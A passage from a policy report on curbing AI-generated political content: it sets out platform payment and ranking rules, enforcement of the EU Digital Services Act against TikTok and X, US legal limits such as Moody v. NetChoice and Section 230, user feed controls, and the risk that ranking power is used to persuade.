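AI slop depends on payment for views, so a platform can make it unprofitable without judging whether each post is true. YouTube denies advertising revenue to channels whose videos are mass-produced or repetitive, a rule it has called its "inauthentic content" policy since July 2025. Creators can still use AI and earn money if their videos differ enough from one another.

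Without advertising revenue, the maker of a video whose host cost $26 loses that money no matter how many people watch, unless someone else pays. A fully automated video costs so little that its maker might keep uploading, hoping to get paid later, or might use the views to sell something.

Enforcement has often followed press reports, as with the channels Tani investigated. Indicator's *AI labels* notes that YouTube banned six channels and stopped paying four others after Indicator reported in February 2026 on AI-generated videos of invented court verdicts. Such cases show that YouTube can act quickly, but they don't show how many similar channels it leaves alone.

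Meta changed its rules on original content in March 2026. exchange4media's *Meta updates policies to reward original creators and limit reposted content* (2026) reports that Facebook now gives more reach to the original source of a post and less to copies. Accounts that repost material without meaningful changes may also lose income. Reaction videos and clips that merely narrate what is on the screen count as unoriginal. The reach rule changes ranking, but the payment rule would discourage copying even if ranking stayed the same.

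The policy as reported covers copying, not AI, which leaves a large gap. A generator can make a new picture for each of the two hundred hospital posts, and none would duplicate anyone else's work. Meta could count near-identical stories as copies, but it would then need to distinguish them from many people's accounts of the same news. Meta also said that views of original short videos doubled in the second half of 2025, but that was before the new rules, so it isn't evidence that they work.

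Payment rules do least against influence operations, which spend money to get attention and don't need to earn money from it. These rules could still remove the commercial channels that such operations hire or imitate. A platform could measure the effect by applying a stricter payment rule to a random half of the channels that qualify for it, then comparing the two halves' uploads and views.

### The measures compared

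The table includes downranking for comparison.

| Measure | Step it acts on | Evidence of effect | Main way round it | Cost to legitimate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and bans by AI developers | Writing | Models seldom refuse political persuasion; effect of bans on reach unclear | Another developer or an open-weight model | Turns away some honest campaigners and satirists |
| Watermarks and provenance data | The file | In early 2026, platforms labelled from 14% (Instagram) to 67% of test posts | Rewording, cropping, or tools that add no mark | Low, unless platforms penalise every marked post |
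| Detectors that need no mark | Upload | 58% to 70% accurate on images from X, and getting worse | Newer generators, or real pictures with false captions | Wrongly flags real photographs |
| "AI-generated" labels | Reading | No detectable change in persuasion by text; a full-screen label reduced exposure | Not disclosing the use of AI | Readers may distrust accurate work |
| Account removal and identity checks | Posting | Should raise costs; effect on reach unclear | New, rented or bought accounts | Mistaken removals and less anonymity |
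| Limits on bulk posting | Posting | Effect on reach unclear | More accounts | Restricts newsrooms and alert services |
| Payment rules | The motive for posting | YouTube has cut off some channels; effect on total supply unclear | Money from sponsors or sales | Lost income for creators whom the platform misjudges |
| Downranking | Ranking | Engagement with repeat offenders on Facebook fell by 16% to 47%; attitudes changed little or not at all | Rewording or new accounts | Harmless posts lose reach by mistake |

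## Who can change the ranking, and what stands in the way?

A platform's managers can change its ranking within a day and change it back just as fast. Governments have less power over the ranking and act more slowly. The first EU case aimed directly at an engagement-based feed reached only preliminary findings in November 2026, and constitutional protection of speech limits what American lawmakers can order. Users can adjust their own feeds, but most keep the default.

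### How Meta lowered political content and raised it again

In February 2021 Facebook began showing some users less political content. By August it was calling the results positive and extending the tests to Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland (Owen, 2021). Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) explains part of the method. When ranking political posts, the company gave less weight to the chance that a user would comment or share, and more to the chance of negative feedback. Facebook warned that news publishers might lose traffic, since the changes affected posts about public affairs in general.

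In February 2024, Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based app, stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user asked for them.

In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta was "bringing back civic content" (quoted in Combs, 2025, *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*). According to Silicon Canals, the company also planned to demote fewer posts for predicted rule violations and to require more confidence before doing so. In the United States, it stopped working with fact-checkers and stopped demoting stories they had rated false. That demotion was one of the few ranking measures that outside researchers had found to substantially affect engagement.

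Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company will treat political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts people don't follow. The invented hospital story could therefore reach strangers on Instagram more easily than in 2024, with no change to the story or the model that wrote it.

Meta cited its users' wishes for both decisions. It also loosened its hate-speech rules that week, and Ben Leiner, a lecturer at the University of Virginia's business school, told Fortune (2025) he thought the company wanted to please the incoming administration and spend less on moderation. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't weigh them without Meta's internal tests. Either way, a safety measure that depends on a company's goodwill can end when the company's political or commercial interests change.

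### What safer ranking costs a platform

Platforms earn most of their money from ads, so less time in the app usually means less revenue. In Stray and colleagues' trial of safer ranking rules, total use fell by about 2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

If Meta's revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 2% drop would cost it about $4 billion a year, based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The real loss could be smaller, because a platform can show more ads per minute, and people who enjoy a feed more may keep using it for longer than a trial lasts. The loss could also be larger if users moved to a rival that had kept its old ranking. A rule that covered every platform would remove that last risk, which is one argument for regulation that a well-meaning company could accept.

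Companies sometimes accept a drop in use. Zuckerberg said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. For AI slop, the safer ranking may even be the more profitable one. When Meta tested giving a lower rank to accounts that post a lot of AI content, viewing rose slightly among the users the test targeted.

The companies also have much better evidence on these effects than anyone else. According to an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not get design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A comparison like that could show how a safer feed affects both well-being and viewing time, but it also withholds a protection from millions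 of people who don't know they are in an experiment.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to regulate ranking. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and none of them requires a platform to rank particular posts higher.

Under Article 27, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and how users can change them. They don't have to publish numerical weights.

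Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed would qualify, as would a list of the country's most popular posts. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to the profiled one. Switching off X's algorithm barely changed opinions in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, so the option probably does little to change the views of people who have used a ranked feed for years.

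Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act have the most potential to change ranking. The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. But each platform writes the first assessment itself, and it can choose evidence that doesn't measure the problem.

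*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report. In the report, TikTok said it tries to avoid showing long runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, even when each video follows its rules. It rated the remaining risk as "Medium", citing figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video in a row on the same theme. TikTok also didn't say how much repetition it tolerates.

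A platform can also leave a product out of its risk reports. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X did not assess Grok, the chatbot built into the site, in any of its three annual risk reports.

An independent auditor has to check each platform's compliance every year, but auditors need a standard to check against. According to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, KPMG declined to give an opinion on part of TikTok's compliance. The European Commission was still investigating whether TikTok had reduced risk adequately, and KPMG said it would need to know the criteria behind that investigation, so it was waiting for the Commission to define adequate risk reduction.

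Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data that platforms don't publish. Detailed rules have governed these requests since October 2025. Researchers can ask for the results of a platform's own experiments, but they can't make it run a new one. This access could help show whether feeds give AI-generated posts more reach than audience taste explains.

### The cases against TikTok and X

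The Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue. The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Opened | What the Commission is examining | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok and elections | December 2024 | Manipulation of recommendations, and political advertising | No finding |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Repeated recommendation of potentially harmful videos | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |
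| X's recommender system | December 2023, extended January 2026 | How X manages the risks of its ranking | No finding |
| Grok on X | January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the chatbot's risks | No finding |
| X's transparency | December 2023 | Blue checks, advertising records and data for researchers | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 |

The first case followed Romania's annulled election and is the closest to this report's subject. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* lists the case's two main topics as coordinated or automated manipulation of the recommender system and TikTok's policies on paid political content. In October 2026 a Commission spokesman said officials were still asking the company for large amounts of evidence and that other European elections might provide more evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia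 Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

Two Romanian members of the European Parliament had already called the delay "a danger to democracy" in January, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The investigation may still have had some effect, since the same report says it led TikTok to detect and label political accounts better. But Romania held its repeat election in May 2025, long before the Commission could decide whether TikTok had handled the first one properly.

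The rabbit-hole case is about mental health and body image, not politics, but it goes further into how a feed works. Officials told Martin that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The regulators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. According to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, they want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users say they want, and make its controls easier to find. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can contest them before a final decision.

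If TikTok made these changes, they would also affect persuasion. A shocking story can now spread because it holds attention, even when viewers dislike it. A feed based on stated preferences might show the hospital story mainly to residents who had asked for local news. But it wouldn't necessarily contain fewer attacks on the other side, as Milli and colleagues found with the tweets people valued most.

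A stricter rule may come first for children. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

X has been more attentive to the DSA since its fine, but none of the three violations concerned ranking. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes two of them, a misleading blue check and an inadequate archive of advertisements. The third was poor access to data for researchers. The EU accepted X's plan to fix the violations in July 2026 (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026), but X is still asking an EU court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, accusing the Commission of "regulatory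 overreach". A Commission spokesman replied that making such laws was the EU's "sovereign right".

Slow enforcement weakens even a large fine. Suppose a safer feed would cost a platform 2% of its EU revenue each year, and the EU accounts for a quarter of its worldwide revenue. Complying then costs 0.5% of worldwide revenue a year. The maximum fine of 6% equals 12 years of that cost, so a company that expected to pay it would comply. But if the company sees only a one in ten chance of the full fine, the expected penalty is 0.6%, little more than the cost of complying for one year. The rabbit-hole case has already taken almost three years, so a company that cared only about money would do better to wait.

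The Commission could act sooner. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the DSA allows interim measures during an investigation if users face serious harm. This is difficult for elections because the Commission would have to prove such harm within a few weeks, and two years haven't been enough to establish what happened in Romania.

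### Why American law makes this harder

In the United States, a feed can count as the platform's own speech. *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024, concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content standards. A state can't override those choices just because it wants a better balance of views.

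Neither Texas nor California could therefore easily order Facebook to show more conservative posts or fewer hostile ones. The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. If it doesn't, a platform that ranks hostile posts lower on principle would have stronger constitutional protection than one that ranks posts only to maximise engagement.

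Private lawsuits face another barrier. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations:

- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed the case to continue. It reasoned from *Moody* that if recommendations are the platform's own expression, they aren't information from somebody else, so Section 230 doesn't protect them.
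- In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. An appeals court in Virginia rejected most of the claims under Section 230, because deciding what to show and in what order is part of a publisher's work.

The argument in *Anderson* is appealing because it stops platforms from calling a feed their own speech in one court and other people's speech in the next. The reply is that a feed can be both. When a newspaper chooses which readers' letters to print, the choice is its own expression, but the letters are still the readers' speech. Congress may have meant to protect that kind of choice.

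Even if every court followed *Anderson*, the ruling would do little about political persuasion. Without Section 230's protection, a lawsuit can go ahead, but the plaintiff still has to show that the platform broke some other law. The mayor could sue for defamation over the hospital story, but as a public official she would have to prove that the platform knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Most misleading political posts aren't defamatory. Platforms might also respond to the risk of lawsuits by demoting anything controversial, including accurate accusations against powerful people.

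State legislators have had more success with rules that don't depend on the content of posts. In 2024 California and New York passed laws that restrict feeds based on a minor's personal data unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while the case continued, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. Such rules could change ranking considerably for teenagers, but few of the people they protect can vote.

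Disclosure rules can also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 the same court blocked parts of another California law that would have made platforms report how they define and handle subjects such as disinformation. A U.S. law requiring risk reports like the DSA's might therefore fail in court, particularly if it required companies to take positions on disputed political categories.

A government can replace the people who control a feed even where it can't tell them how to rank posts. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or see the app banned, partly because of fears that China could manipulate its recommendations. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the government's separate concern about Chinese access to Americans' data. A year later, a new company with mostly non-Chinese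 investors took over, with responsibility for retraining the algorithm on American users' data.

### Letting users choose

User controls avoid the question of what a government may order. Meta lets people adjust how much political content they see. In late 2025, Pinterest and TikTok added settings that let users see less AI-generated material.

Such a setting can reduce only the posts that a platform recognises as AI-generated. In Indicator's audit, TikTok labelled about a third of the AI-generated test posts. At that rate, if the setting hid every labelled post and no others, a user who had been seeing 30 AI-generated videos a day would still see about 20. The remaining videos might also be more deceptive than average, because people who want to deceive have more reason to avoid a label.

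Some controls barely work on any kind of content. According to Martin, the Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while, and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Mozilla Foundation tested similar buttons on YouTube in 2022 and estimated that "not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while blocking a channel prevented 43%.

Defaults matter as well. Most of Gauthier and colleagues' participants already used X's ranked feed, even though a chronological one was available. People who change a setting may also be the least likely to be persuaded by propaganda in the first place.

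A more ambitious idea is to let users choose who ranks the posts they see. The platform would still store posts and enforce its basic rules, while an outside service, often called middleware, would decide the order. A user could pick a service run by a local newspaper, a church or a university. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets people subscribe to feeds that other users built. The browser extensions in Piccardi's and Stray's experiments also reordered posts, without the platforms' help.

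The main obstacles are access and legal risk. A platform can break an extension by changing its website, or threaten the developer with a lawsuit. Ethan Zuckerman, the researcher who studies random samples of YouTube, sued Meta in 2024 to establish that he could release a tool for unfollowing everyone on Facebook at once. A judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool yet. An outside ranking service would also need to read its users' feeds, including friends' private posts, so a dishonest service could misuse the data.

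Choice could also increase polarization if people picked services that favored their own side. The group attacking the mayor might launch one under a name like "Local Health Watch" and rank its story first. But each service would control only its subscribers' feeds, so a bad one would do less damage than a bad decision by the owner of a whole platform.

### Ranking power is also power to persuade

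The most serious objection to relying on ranking is that anyone who can bury the false hospital story can also bury a true one. If the mayor really were planning to close the hospital, a friendly platform owner could rank the nurses' posts lower, and the nurses might never know. The owner would only have to change a few settings, while a campaign has to pay to reach people.

There is some evidence for this concern. In one experiment, seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted political views in one direction, although the experiment couldn't establish whether anyone at the company intended the shift. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden.

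A deliberate slant might now be harder to find in the code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to write his views into the algorithm, because a model trained on reactions learns to promote posts that make people angry. He was commenting on the January 2026 release. X has since published its weights, but these don't reveal what the trained model has learned. If he is right, misuse is also hard to prove, because a model could learn the same slant from its users without any instruction from the owner.

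Governments could misuse ranking as well. Under the DSA's crisis procedure, the Commission can require the largest platforms to take temporary measures, and eucrim reports that officials are preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation. Supporters see this as preparation for another case like Romania's, but a government could use similar powers to silence opponents by calling their posts manipulation. Cook and Chan note that American officials already describe the DSA as censorship. The US government's pressure on platforms raises the same problem if Leiner is right about why Meta changed its rules.

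One argument for regulating ranking is that somebody has to put the posts in order, and without outside rules the platform's owner decides alone how to do it. Even a chronological feed favors whoever posts most often.

Another reply is to restrict the signals a platform uses instead of the opinions it promotes. The Commission's demand that TikTok stop relying on viewing time applies equally to every party. Rules like this are harder for a government to turn against its opponents, and US courts may be more likely to uphold them. But they are less precise. Li and Gao's threshold for replies, for example, hardly affected false claims. A rule that names harmful subjects could have more effect on the hospital story but would be easier to abuse.

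A third approach is to divide the power. Legislators could set general duties, an independent regulator could enforce them, courts could review its decisions, and researchers could check what users actually see. The Commission's TikTok investigation suggests that such checks don't require a company's source code. Its investigators used internal documents and about 20,000 videos, and one official told Martin they "had enough information without" the exact algorithm. But the investigators keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests to check the regulator.

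Regular public measurements would help outsiders detect changes to a platform's ranking. A platform could keep a small random group of users on a chronological feed, as Twitter once did, and publish every month how much more reach its ranking gives each party's politicians than the chronological feed does. An outside auditor could check the figures against volunteers' feeds. If one party's extra reach suddenly doubled while its posts drew the same reactions per view as before, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the company had changed.
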